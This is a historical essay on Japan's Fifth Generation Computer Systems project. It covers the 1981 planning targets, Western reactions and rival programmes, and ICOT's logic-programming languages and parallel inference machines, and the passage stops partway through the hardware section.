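# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, 1982–1992: promises, alarm and outcome

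## What did Japan set out to build, and what exactly did it promise?

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project was a Japanese research programme that ran from 1982 to 1992, followed by a year of finishing work. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned it and spent more than ¥50 billion on it. MITI wanted to build a new kind of computer that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. The researchers built parallel machines for logical inference, but none could converse freely, and industry did not adopt them.

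### The end of "catch-up"

Engineers usually number the generations of computers by their components. Yuji Yamadori gave the standard list in the Office of Naval Research Asian Office's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1993): first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and fourth, very dense integrated circuits (VLSI). Each generation was faster and smaller than the last, but all four shared the design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. The fifth generation was supposed to break with that design, not just use a new component.

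MITI had a good deal of influence over Japan's computer makers. It picked technologies that it thought the country would need and subsidised joint research among competitors. In the late 1970s it brought five rival computer makers into a joint project on dense chips. The goal of such projects had nearly always been to match something that already existed abroad. S. Okamatsu, who directed electronics policy in the ministry's machinery and information bureau, acknowledged this in an October 1981 discussion printed in JIPDEC (1982). He said that policy so far had been "one of catch-up" and that the new project was a complete departure from it. He argued that Japan, which now produced a tenth of the world's output, owed the world some original research, and that a crowded country with few natural resources would have to live by its technology.

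Government and industry set up the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body, in 1967. According to Yamadori, who worked there, MITI first requested a study of an "epoch-making" computer in the mid-1970s. The main investigation began in 1979 under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo. He chaired a committee of 22 people from universities, national laboratories, the state telephone corporation, the large computer makers, and computer users including a bank and a shipbuilder.

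Three sub-committees did the detailed work. Hajime Karatsu of Matsushita Communication Industry led the one on systems and their uses, and Hideo Aiso of Keio University led the one on computer architecture. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the information sciences division of the Electrotechnical Laboratory, MITI's research centre for electronics, led the third, on basic theory. His laboratory had an unusually large share in the planning and supplied half of the ten members of the project's task group. One of them, Koichi Furukawa, later recalled well over a hundred meetings before the end of 1981.

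The committee published its findings that autumn as JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The 89-page report contains the written targets for judging the later results. But these targets were a committee's proposal, and MITI had not yet secured funding for them when the report appeared.

### Why logic?

The planners wanted computers to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, which they called knowledge information processing. Existing machines mostly did arithmetic. A store of such facts and rules is a knowledge base, and logic programming is a way of writing one so that a computer can run it. The committee took Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, which dates from the early 1970s, as the starting point for the project's own core language.

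A small family is enough to show how it works:

- Fact: Hana is a parent of Ken.
- Fact: Ken is a parent of Yuki.
- Rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and that Y is a parent of Z.

Suppose a user asks who Yuki's grandparent is. The computer takes the rule, puts Yuki in the place of Z, and looks for a parent of Yuki. It finds Ken in the second fact. It then looks for a parent of Ken and finds Hana in the first fact, so it infers that Hana is a grandparent of Yuki, a statement that was not in the knowledge base. The programmer only stated what a grandparent is and did not write a procedure for finding one. The computer can also use the same three lines to answer the reverse question, who Hana's grandchildren are.

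The committee measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS, and defined one inference as a single syllogism, roughly the step from the two facts to the grandparent. It estimated that a 1981 computer needed between 100 and 1,000 ordinary instructions per inference.

Researchers in artificial intelligence had obvious uses for such a machine, but logic attracted the planners because it also seemed to solve a problem for hardware designers. The committee expected that within a few years a single chip would hold a large processor of about 100,000 gates, making it cheap to build a computer out of many processors. But a conventional program is a sequence of steps, which is hard to divide among processors when each step depends on the one before. A logic program leaves much of the order open. To find Yuki's grandparents, for example, one processor can search for the parents of one parent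 while another searches for the parents of the other.

JIPDEC's committee believed that inference contains a lot of parallelism of this kind. It hoped to exploit this with data flow machines, in which an operation starts as soon as its inputs arrive, whatever its place in the program. Databases also fitted the scheme, since a table of parents and children is already a list of facts. One notation could express the stored knowledge, the program and the user's question.

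The plan depended heavily on the committee's explanation of why artificial intelligence had not progressed further. Its members conceded that programs for understanding language could still handle only small vocabularies and narrow subjects, and that work on machine translation had declined once researchers found out how hard it was. They blamed three things: researchers tended to lose interest once they had solved a problem in principle, computers built for arithmetic were too slow at inference for large experiments, and preparing the data and programs took a great deal of labour. They judged the lack of computing power the most harmful.

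If that was right, a fast enough inference machine would make the other goals achievable. If the obstacle was that nobody knew how to represent everyday knowledge, or how people understand a sentence, then a machine a thousand times faster would mostly fail in the same ways, only sooner. The speech and translation targets depended on which view was correct, while the speed target did not.

The 1981 plan also covered more than logic programming. It listed 26 research themes and six candidate hardware designs, including a logic programming machine and an improved von Neumann machine. The committee planned to narrow the six designs to three midway through the project and to one or two by the end.

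### The targets

The finished system would have three main parts. An inference machine would replace the central processor, a knowledge base machine would replace memory and files, and an "intelligent interface" would replace the usual input and output equipment. A spoken question would pass through all of them. The interface would work out the sentence's structure and then its meaning, using context. The inference machine would use its knowledge of the subject to fill in what the speaker had left unsaid, then solve the problem. Finally, the system would remove anything self-evident from the answer and turn the rest into speech.

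For most of these abilities the committee set a final target, and for several an interim one to reach on the way.

| Ability | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | – | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS |
| Knowledge base | – | 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, with retrieval within several seconds |
| Machine translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, several languages, 90% accuracy, at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
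| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in a variety of professional fields |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Simple sentences | 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors in speech |
| Spoken dialogue | – | 10,000 words and "natural conversation" |
| Recognising who is speaking | – | A few hundred people or more |
| Pictures | 10,000 stored images | About 100,000 stored images |
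| The board game Go | "Subgrade" 10 | Grade 1 |

The plan called for machines that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). According to the committee, machines of the day ran at about 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so the target required a speedup of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. At 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions per inference, the target equals 10 billion to 1 trillion instructions per second.

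Better components could not have supplied the whole speedup. Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches, and gallium arsenide chips were both expected to switch more than ten times faster than silicon. The committee left them out of the plan because another project was developing them and they would probably arrive too late. Even with components ten times faster, parallel processing and specialised design would have had to supply a further factor of at least 100, so the project could not treat parallelism as optional.

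The other targets are less exact than they look. The committee's table said that people would edit the 10% left over from 90% accuracy, but not whether these percentages referred to words, sentences or whole passages. The committee also set no test for "natural conversation". The words in a dictionary and the rules in a knowledge base can be counted, but 10,000 rules could make a very good adviser or a useless one, depending on the rules.

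### The larger promises

Besides these figures, the committee made predictions without numbers. It wrote that the intelligence of the new systems would improve enough to "approach that of a human being". Elsewhere it described steps leading "ultimately" to information processing comparable to the human brain, but left open whether the project's ten years would be enough. It was bolder about robots, which it believed would have senses and intelligence approaching those of people in the 1990s, and would work in mines, on the sea floor, on farms and in nursing.

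The social promises were wider still. JIPDEC's committee began with four needs that it expected Japan to have in the 1990s, and presented the new computers as part of the answer to each:

- Factories had become efficient while farming, fishing, distribution, public services and office work had not. Computers would raise productivity there too. The committee even saw signs that farming and fishing might turn into food industries capable of feeding the whole country.
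- Japan, short of land and fuel, had to compete abroad and also contribute to the world. It would treat information as a new resource, comparable to food and energy, and translation systems would ease dealings with other countries.
- The country produced only about 15% of its own energy. Computers would cut waste, improve the conversion of energy, simulate new sources and reduce the need to travel.
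- By 1990, 12% of the population would be 65 or older. Better medical information systems, lifelong education and work from home would help to contain the costs.

These passages explain why a ministry of trade might pay for research in logic. They set no specification that a prototype could have met. Cheaper health care for the old, for example, depends on hospitals, budgets and laws at least as much as on inference speed. The passages also gave later readers plenty of material for a much grander picture of the project than its technical tables support.

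The committee also wanted developers to take care that rulers did not use computers as a tool for governing people, and that computers did not "turn against mankind". It asked for safeguards against a runaway computer, and counted the machine's own improved intelligence as one of them.

The committee planned to complete prototypes in 1990 and expected wide use during the following decade. Its members wrote that targets should be ambitious to stimulate original work, but that they could amend the final target at the intermediate stages. They also considered the early discovery that an approach would fail to be worth as much as a success. These rules are sensible for research, but they make it harder to judge later whether a missing feature is a broken promise or a revision the plan had allowed for.

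### From the report to ICOT

MITI and JIPDEC presented the plan at the International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems, held in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981. The proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, edited by Moto-oka, open with the committee's preliminary report of about ninety pages, followed by papers by Karatsu, Fuchi, Aiso and the people who had planned the separate parts. Six researchers from the United States, Britain, France and West Germany gave invited lectures. They included Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a leading builder of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to practical problems. The foreign guests were generally impressed, and some left uneasy.

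On the last afternoon Okamatsu explained that little of the project existed yet. The ministry had ¥15 million for that year, enough to investigate which technologies deserved public money, how to schedule the project and what sort of organisation should do the work. It had asked for about ¥500 million for the first full year and wanted about ¥10 billion for the first three. Okamatsu's colleagues were arguing over these sums with the Ministry of Finance "day after day". The project would have three phases, with three years on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on a complete prototype. If it began in 1982 it would end in 1992, two years after the committee's date of 1990.

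Okamatsu also argued that government should pay for research that was risky, expensive and slow to reach the market but likely to affect many industries, because private firms would be slow to take it up. That argument suits a research programme better than a product plan. Closing the conference, Moto-oka likewise described the project as a vehicle for experiments, the "space shuttle of the knowledge world". He conceded that the planners had lacked the resources to do much about applications, which he took to be the main criticism he had heard all week.

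The government approved the project in 1982 and joined private companies in founding the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to carry it out. The 1981 report had recommended a neutral central body with a small permanent core and other staff on loan from government, industry and universities. ICOT largely followed that pattern, and most of its researchers came from the computer makers. Fuchi, who had chaired the sub-committee on basic theory and cared most about logic, left the Electrotechnical Laboratory to direct ICOT's research centre, which put him in charge of deciding which of the 26 themes came first.

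## Why did the plan alarm the United States and Europe, and who doubted it?

Western governments took a speculative research plan seriously largely because it came from Japan. Japanese car makers had won a large share of the American market in the 1970s. By 1981 Japanese firms also sold most of the world's 64-kilobit memory chips, then the newest kind. Several of these firms had taken part in MITI's joint project on dense chips. Brian Gaines, a computer scientist working in Canada, argued in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) that this record made Japan's high-technology plans credible.

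Japan's record in cars and memory chips was weaker evidence that the project would succeed than it seemed. Japanese firms had learned to make those known products better and more cheaply, but nobody had yet made a computer that reasoned and conversed.

Expert systems were the other half of the case. At the Tokyo conference, a visitor from the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation confirmed that his company was already using them internally. Its best-known system, XCON, checked customers' orders and worked out which components each computer needed. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, was critical of the alarm. But he agreed, in the drafts of his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), that expert systems had begun to produce results that companies would pay for.

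Much of the press also confused the fifth generation with a separate supercomputer project, Gaines complained. MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory and six computer companies had started that project in January 1982 to build a machine for ordinary arithmetic, with a target of 10 billion operations a second. It threatened an established American business. Readers could easily conclude that a single Japanese project would produce machines that could think and also outperform the fastest American computers.

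McCarthy attributed some of the reaction to timing. Productivity had stagnated in the West, journalists had tired of the energy crisis, and artificial intelligence was due for the round of publicity it seemed to get every seven years.

### The first reactions, in Tokyo

Foreigners who heard the plan in person were calmer than those who read about it later. In JIPDEC's published minutes of the conference's last session, on 22 October 1981, Schorr, from IBM's research division, called the project high-risk basic research and expected a lot of it to succeed and some of it to fail. The visitor from Digital thought even partial success would matter, and no visitor in the minutes described a fight for survival.

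Norbert Szyperski, who chaired West Germany's national computing research centre, was more suspicious. He called the name "fifth generation" a very good marketing idea. He could not believe that Japanese industry would wait ten years to bring out products, and guessed that the project's goals reflected what its laboratories were already developing. If he was right, the threat would arrive well before 1990. But MITI had so far paid only for a study.

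Other guests had doubts about the planning. Jacques-Louis Lions, the president of the French computing institute INRIA, agreed with most of the goals but thought the planners had not consulted users enough. He also asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would get all the results. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards had heard many people call the project too broad, and replied that nobody could judge this without knowing its resources. He asked the planners to publish a list of what the project was not. C. Read, who ran a research organisation for the British banks and advised Margaret Thatcher on information technology, worried about surveillance and unemployment. He had "grave reservations" about the plan unless studies of how people should use the machines accompanied the engineering.

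I. Toda, a panellist from Japan's state telephone corporation, said that it was extremely difficult to design a general-purpose machine in a field where people had so little experience, and suggested building systems for particular uses first. He also estimated that turning basic research into commercial products would take more than ten times the effort of the research itself.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's forecasts

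Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck wrote a book about this worry in 1983. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) set out the argument for readers of the magazine *Creative Computing* in *The fifth generation*. They argued that wealth had once come from land, labour and capital, but would in future come from knowledge. They compared expert systems to the hand-built motor cars of 1890 and said that Japan intended to mass-produce such systems. Whoever did so first, they argued, would gain an advantage in nearly every industry, because nearly every industry uses knowledge.

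Most of their expectations are definite enough to check:

| What they expected | By when | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan mass-produces machines that converse, learn and draw inferences | The 1990s | Such machines on sale in large numbers |
| Office and professional workers become more productive "by orders of magnitude" | Once the machines are in use | Output per worker at least a hundred times higher |
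| Japan takes a distant lead in the world's information business, even if the project only partly succeeds | No date | Japanese firms far ahead in computers and software |
| Japan dominates markets for conventional manufactured goods as well | No date | Japan's share of world trade |
| Japan has an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world | "Perhaps" the mid-1990s | A clear Japanese lead in technology and the economy |

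They thought the United States could lose control of artificial intelligence, with severe effects on its industry, standard of living and national defence. The book also mentions the "wimpish end" of the American century. They hedged little, writing "perhaps" before the date and remarking that the odds were better than they seemed. Their boldest claim was that Japan would lead even if ICOT missed most of its targets, which left the forecast very little room to be wrong.

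Feigenbaum and McCorduck made the funding sound more certain than it was. They wrote that the Japanese government had announced in October 1981 that it planned to spend about $450 million over the decade, which industry would match or perhaps double. The ¥10 billion that Okamatsu wanted for the first three years was still only a request, and was worth about $43 million at the time. MITI eventually spent about half of the $450 million at the 1981 exchange rate, but the yen had risen so much by 1992 that the sum was then worth around $400 million.

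Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited ICOT in August 1982 and saw little that looked threatening. About forty researchers sat at long tables in one room. They had a couple of Apple II home computers, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. Some of the staff came from firms that had lent them only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to become an international embarrassment. So some of Japan's own computer makers doubted the plan while it was beginning to alarm American readers. Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated the staff from these firms as a morale problem that Fuchi would solve by converting them or sending them home, but could equally have seen them as informed witnesses.

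### The doubters

McCarthy wrote at least three drafts of his review between September and November 1983. He thought "knowledge information processing" was a vague term that promised important advances towards artificial intelligence but was "noncommittal about specific performance".

This complaint is wrong as a description of the whole 1981 plan, which included a table of numerical targets. It does fit the summary that JIPDEC circulated in March 1982, which lists functions such as learning and inference but gives no figures for speed or vocabulary. It also has some force against the full plan, since counts of words and rules do not measure intelligence. McCarthy added that the project had not defined the level of intelligence it was aiming for, or the applications, and the committee's tables give that criticism a good deal of support.

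McCarthy had little doubt that ICOT would build parallel machines for logic programming, which he called "a straightforward engineering task". He was much less confident that the project could move the main use of computers to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years. That would need common sense, the everyday understanding that people rarely state, which required fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule. McCarthy worked on this problem himself, and when he visited ICOT he asked who was studying it there and was told "no-one". He did not think it a suitable subject for engineers on loan from computer companies for three years.

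He softened this judgement slightly between drafts of the *Review*. In September he could not be optimistic that ICOT would reach the goal. By the October draft he doubted only that it would do so "in the time set", and he added that any progress was likely to be very important.

McCarthy also disliked the proposed remedy. He argued that the Apollo moon programme had worked because its planners could foresee nearly all the steps to the goal and cut whatever did not contribute, whereas nobody knew which research in artificial intelligence would turn out to matter. He wanted governments to fund the best proposals that researchers came up with themselves, and pointed out that the integrated circuits of the 1980s came from an approach that had failed to win government support in 1960.

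Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, a prominent critic of his own field, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He recalled that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, had written in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, a standard that would leave the Japanese little to do. Weizenbaum thought the prospects of full success were "very dim" if "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He expected the Japanese to build remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

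Much of Weizenbaum's review is a moral argument against replacing human company with machines and against military research. That argument has no bearing on whether Japan would succeed. But Weizenbaum also pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold artificial intelligence software. Feigenbaum, a leading voice warning of the threat, therefore stood to gain if people believed him, although this does not make his forecasts false.

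In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), J. Marshall Unger, an American linguist who specialised in Japanese, argued that Japan was looking to artificial intelligence to get around the difficulties of its script, and that this hope was misplaced. Written Japanese combines thousands of Chinese characters with two sets of syllabic signs, which made typing and office computing slow. Unger's argument explains the dictation typewriter and the emphasis on natural language better than it explains why the planners chose logic programming or wanted parallel processors.

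### The supporters of logic programming

Logic programming researchers judged the project mainly by its technical direction, which most of them liked. Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, a founder of the field, welcomed the choice of logic programming in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (1982). He believed that logic could serve artificial intelligence, databases and software specification together, and that it suited parallel computers. David H. D. Warren, who had written an early and fast Prolog compiler, discussed both the project and the foreign reaction to it in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982), published a year after the Tokyo conference.

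Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli specialist in the same field, visited ICOT in 1982 and published a report on the trip in 1983, which Shapiro (1992) later quoted. He expected success to come less from money, staff numbers or individual brilliance than from the leaders' "coherent vision", the enthusiasm they generated and a promising line of research. He also understood that the project would do original work and share the results internationally, whereas others feared a secretive trade offensive.

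These researchers knew more about the chosen method than almost anyone, but the project also gave their small field money and standing that it had never had. This overlap of expertise and interest was clear in the *Panel on the Fifth Generation Project* (1983), held at the main international conference on artificial intelligence. Three of its four contributors worked in logic programming. They were Kowalski, Hervé Gallaire, a pioneer of logic databases, and Toshio Yokoi of ICOT. Only Robert Dewar of New York University came from outside the field.

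### Four Western programmes

The alarm coincided with a great deal of new spending. Four programmes were especially large:

- **Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States.** William Norris, the head of Control Data, brought American electronics firms together in 1982 to pool research, and MCC opened in Austin, Texas, the following year under Admiral Bobby Inman. Its members paid roughly $60 million a year in the mid-1980s for work on chip packaging, design software, databases and artificial intelligence. Its best-known project, Cyc, tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, the very subject that McCarthy had found missing at ICOT. MCC never became the force its founders had hoped for, and its members voted to close it in 2000.
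- **Strategic Computing, United States.** The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published its plan in October 1983 and spent about $1 billion over the next decade. It wanted a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. DARPA helped to bring parallel computers into use, but got nowhere near general machine intelligence.
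- **Alvey Programme, Britain.** A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended it in 1982, and it ran until 1990 with about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million. It covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and the way people use computers. It got firms and universities to work together but did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of ICOT's backers, bought 80% of ICL, the country's main computer maker.
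- **ESPRIT, European Community.** Member states approved the main programme in February 1984 with 1.5 billion European currency units for five years, half from the Community and half from the participants. It paid for joint research across borders on chips, software and office and factory systems, and continued in later phases until 1998. European computer makers went on losing ground to American and Asian competitors.

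### Did Japan cause them?

In his 1992 *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel, a German researcher who had lectured at the 1981 conference, called MCC, Alvey, ESPRIT and two European research institutes "a direct consequence" of the Japanese project. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, also presents MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as a response to Japan's challenge.

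Of the large foreign programmes, Britain's had the clearest link to the Japanese plan. Japan had invited Britain to join, and a delegation of civil servants, academics and business people attended the Tokyo conference. They concluded that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach than to join the project, and the Alvey committee followed. But Britain also had domestic reasons to act. ICL was already in trouble, and British researchers in artificial intelligence had wanted more money since a hostile government review led to cuts in their support in the 1970s.

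ESPRIT fits the claim less well. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun pressing Europe's largest electronics firms to cooperate before the Tokyo conference, and the firms were at least as worried about American competition as about Japanese. DARPA had funded artificial intelligence research for two decades and, by Weizenbaum's estimate, had spent about $500 million on computing. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves quoted a Pentagon official who would fund an American fifth generation project if someone could find "a good defense application" for it.

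Bibel proposed to measure a project's effect by asking what would have happened without it. He did not make that comparison for each programme, but MCC and ESPRIT seem likely to have existed in some form without ICOT. Their founders were already worried about Japanese memory chips, which gave them a reason to pool research, and they would probably have had much of the same political support.

People who wanted such programmes used Japan's project to argue for them. McCarthy wrote that Western computer scientists had taken it as an occasion for "spurring on their colleagues and their governments". Gaines observed that Japan's credibility now gave legitimacy to related research in the West. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* that several areas of the field would make solid progress within a decade whether or not the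 Japanese succeeded.

The Japanese plan therefore explains the timing of the new money, and probably some of the amount, better than it explains why people wanted it or how researchers used it. None of the four programmes made logic programming its central method. The work of the two institutes on Bibel's list was closer to ICOT's. Bull, ICL and Siemens founded the European Computer-Industry Research Centre in Munich in 1984, with Gallaire as its director, and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science opened soon afterwards. Both became well known for their versions of Prolog.

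## What did the researchers build, and what did they leave out?

ICOT built computers for running logic programs, at first with one processor and later with hundreds, and wrote an operating system, databases and trial applications for them. By the time it started work in 1982, it had dropped machine translation and most research on speech and images. Much of the foreign alarm of 1983 and 1984 was therefore about capabilities that ICOT was no longer trying to develop.

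### The cuts of 1982

Fuchi gave the reasons in his keynote speech at the project's final conference in June 1992. He said that the 1981 conference had discussed many dreams, and that the plans had become "much more modest" by the launch. David Kahaner, who reported on Asian computing for the US Navy, printed the speech in the *ONRASIA Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992).

He gave two reasons for dropping machine translation. Nobody could complete such an intelligent system in ten years without first improving basic theory and computers. Some Japanese companies had also begun to develop simpler translation systems, and ICOT would have had to compete with them. Pattern recognition, the field that covers speech and pictures, had just received ten years of public funding through another MITI project. Fuchi's group also found that research in that field was at a different stage from its own.

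Fuchi compared the 1981 plan to a camel, the proverbial horse designed by a committee, and said the planners' enthusiasm had given it some extra humps. He had pushed the project towards parallel inference, an idea he dated to about 1976.

By 1992 critics were calling the project a failure, so Fuchi had a motive to say that it had dropped the hardest targets early. But his account has support from the mid-1980s, when Gaines observed in *Sixth Generation Computing* that ICOT had concentrated on fast Prolog machines and database machines. Fuchi was less convincing when he blamed the criticism on an "exaggerated image" of the project, because the target of translation with 90% accuracy came from the committee whose theory group he had led.

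Other organisations took up some of the abandoned work. In 1986 a public fund and eight electronics companies set up the Japan Electronic Dictionary Research Institute, where ICOT's Toshio Yokoi led the work on dictionaries for translation and other language software. That same year ATR, a new telecommunications research institute in western Japan, began work on interpreting telephone calls. The Science and Technology Agency had meanwhile received a proposal for a "sixth generation" programme. According to Gaines's summary, the proposal covered speech, images, learning and how people use computers, and drew on psychology and physiology as well as computer science.

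ICOT kept the inference machine. Its main goal was to build a prototype with about a thousand processors that would reach the target speed set in 1981, and the software to run it.

### Three stages and an extra year

ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before. Furukawa's summary of the project, which the Office of Naval Research Asian Office reprinted in 1993, gives the budgets:

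| Stage | Financial years | MITI's spending | Main machine | Main language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | ¥8 billion | PSI | ESP, an extended Prolog |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | ¥22 billion | Multi-PSI | GHC, then KL1 |
| Final, as planned | 1989–91 | ¥21 billion | PIM | KL1 |
| Final, extra year | 1992 | ¥3.6 billion (estimate) | PIM | KL1 |

ICOT's research staff grew from about 40 in 1982 to about 100 in 1992, almost all of them under 35. Their employers took them back after three or four years, so nearly 200 Japanese researchers worked there in total. According to Kahaner, 75 foreign researchers from 12 countries also took part, but only seven worked at ICOT for a year or more.

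About halfway through the final stage, MITI extended it from three years to four to leave time for evaluating and improving the complete system. The hardware probably needed the extra year too. *Parallel Inference System*, a handout ICOT prepared for the June 1992 conference, still described all five models of the final machine as under development.

### A workstation for Prolog

Few people had done large projects in Prolog before 1982, so ICOT first needed a computer on which its own staff could write programs. That computer was the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-processor workstation with hardware specialised for Prolog. It ran at roughly 30,000 LIPS, within the range the 1981 committee had given for existing computers, but a researcher no longer had to share the machine with dozens of other users.

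PSI programmers used ESP (Extended Self-contained Prolog), which added object-oriented programming to Prolog. Object-oriented programs group data with the operations that apply to it, which helps keep large programs organized. ICOT wrote the workstation's whole operating system, SIMPOS, in ESP, showing that a logic language could handle files, windows and other everyday work as well as puzzles. ICOT also built a database machine, DELTA. *Research and development*, an ICOT progress report from the intermediate stage, presents it as a first step towards the knowledge base machine.

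The processor of the first PSI filled more than ten circuit boards, and 80 megabytes of memory took up another 16. The second version needed three boards for the processor and four for the memory. ICOT and its partners made about 500 PSIs across all versions and used them for most of the project's early work on expert systems and language.

Furukawa calculated that single-processor speed quadrupled every three years. He gave the same rate for the number of components on a chip, so most of the gain in speed may have come from the chips. A much larger gain had to come from using many processors together, and ICOT changed its programming language for this purpose.

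### From Prolog to committed choice

The family from the 1981 example can show what changed. Suppose the knowledge base now also states that Taro is a parent of Ken, and that Taro is a doctor. A user asks for a parent of Ken who is a doctor. A Prolog system works as follows:

1. It tries the facts in the order in which the programmer wrote them, finds that Hana is a parent of Ken, and takes her as the candidate.
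2. It looks for a fact that Hana is a doctor and finds none.
3. It goes back to its last choice, erases Hana, and takes the next parent, Taro.
4. It finds that Taro is a doctor and gives him as the answer.

This return to an earlier choice is called backtracking. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (2023) describes it as Prolog's way of recovering from failure, since the language always starts with the first rule and the leftmost question.

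Backtracking is awkward on a parallel machine. While one processor checks whether Hana is a doctor, a second might already be looking up her address and a third writing her a letter. If the check fails, the system has to find and undo everything the others did with her name. With hundreds of processors, this takes a lot of bookkeeping, and the system can't undo output such as a letter it has already printed.

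Shapiro proposed a solution during his visit to ICOT in 1982. He designed a subset of a new language, Concurrent Prolog, without backtracking. Körner, Leuschel and colleagues explain in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) that he wanted to avoid the complications of combining backtracking with processes that run at the same time. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory of Imperial College London were developing similar languages, the Relational Language and then Parlog. Kazunori Ueda studied all of these and in 1985 published Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), which had simpler rules and about the same expressive power.

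A rule in GHC has a head, which describes the request that it can answer, a guard, which contains tests, and a body, which contains the work to do if the tests succeed. The system handles a request in four steps:

1. It finds all the rules whose heads match the request and evaluates their guards, in parallel if it can.
2. A guard can examine the values in the request but cannot change them. If it needs a value that another process has not yet produced, it waits.
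3. As soon as one guard succeeds, the system commits to that rule and discards the others. This is called committed choice.
4. Only then does the body run and give values to variables. Nobody can withdraw these values later.

To find the doctor in GHC, the programmer writes one rule that keeps a candidate who is a doctor and another that drops a candidate who is not. The program lists Ken's parents and starts one process for Hana and one for Taro, which can run at the same time on different processors. Exactly one rule's guard succeeds for each person, so the system commits to the right rule and has nothing to undo.

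Other processes can safely use a value as soon as it appears. Because of the waiting in step 2, programmers do not have to write separate instructions to stop one process from reading data before another has produced it. They can still make mistakes with this waiting, for example by making two processes wait for each other, so that both stop. *On the Introduction of Guarded Lists in Bach* (2023), a paper about a later language, calls such suspensions "intricate" and presents avoiding them as an advantage.

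GHC gave up Prolog's automatic search. Suppose the programmer writes the two facts about Ken's parents as two GHC rules, one answering "Hana" and the other "Taro". Both apply, so the system may commit to Hana, find that she is not a doctor, and fail without ever trying Taro. To avoid this, the programmer has to list and test the candidates explicitly, as above.

Programs also lost the ability to run in several directions. Körner and colleagues use a two-line program called "append" to test whether a language is really Prolog. It joins two lists, but it can also find every way to split a list in two. In GHC, the usual version of append waits until it receives the first list, so it can only join lists.

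Takashi Chikayama turned GHC into a practical language, Kernel Language 1 (KL1), using a "flat" form of GHC in which guards contain only simple built-in tests. A programmer can write what a KL1 program should compute, then add notes on which processor should run each part. Changing these notes affects the speed but not the answer, which made it much easier to experiment with ways of dividing the work.

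Fuchi admitted in his keynote that some of ICOT's researchers resisted the switch. But Furukawa considered GHC the achievement most important to the project's success, because it let one group build hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it. According to Körner and colleagues, the word "kernel" reflected a wish to restore Prolog's search later, but KL1 kept its basic character to the end. Groups outside Japan wrote parallel versions of full Prolog, such as Aurora and MUSE, which let different processors explore different choices. So running in parallel did not require giving up backtracking, at least on shared-memory computers.

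### The parallel inference machines

The first substantial parallel machine was the Multi-PSI, which ICOT showed in 1988. To save time, the engineers connected up to 64 PSI processors in a grid, so that only the network controller was new. ICOT then made copies, and programmers had a parallel computer to work on while the final hardware was still being designed.

The final hardware was the Parallel Inference Machine, or PIM. Five manufacturers each built a different model, because ICOT wanted to compare ways of connecting processors. The processor numbers and cycle times below come from *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*:

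| Model | Manufacturer | Maximum processors | Connections | Cycle time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | Fujitsu | 512 | Clusters of eight, joined in a hypercube | 60 (design) |
| PIM/m | Mitsubishi Electric | 256 | Grid | 65 |
| PIM/c | Hitachi | 256 | Clusters of eight, joined by a crossbar switch | 50 (design) |
| PIM/k | Toshiba | 16 | One cluster with two levels of cache memory | 100 |
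| PIM/i | Oki | 16 | Two clusters of eight | 100 (design) |

Three of the cycle times are design specifications, not measurements. The processors add up to 1,056, which is where ICOT's figure of "about 1,000 processors in total" comes from. But they were spread across five separate machines, and the largest had about half of the thousand processors the plan called for.

*Parallel Inference System* gives speeds for only two models, PIM/p and PIM/m. Each of their processors performed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second. A reduction, KL1's nearest equivalent to a logical inference, replaces one request with the body of a rule. ICOT concluded that a full PIM/p would reach about 250 million reductions per second.

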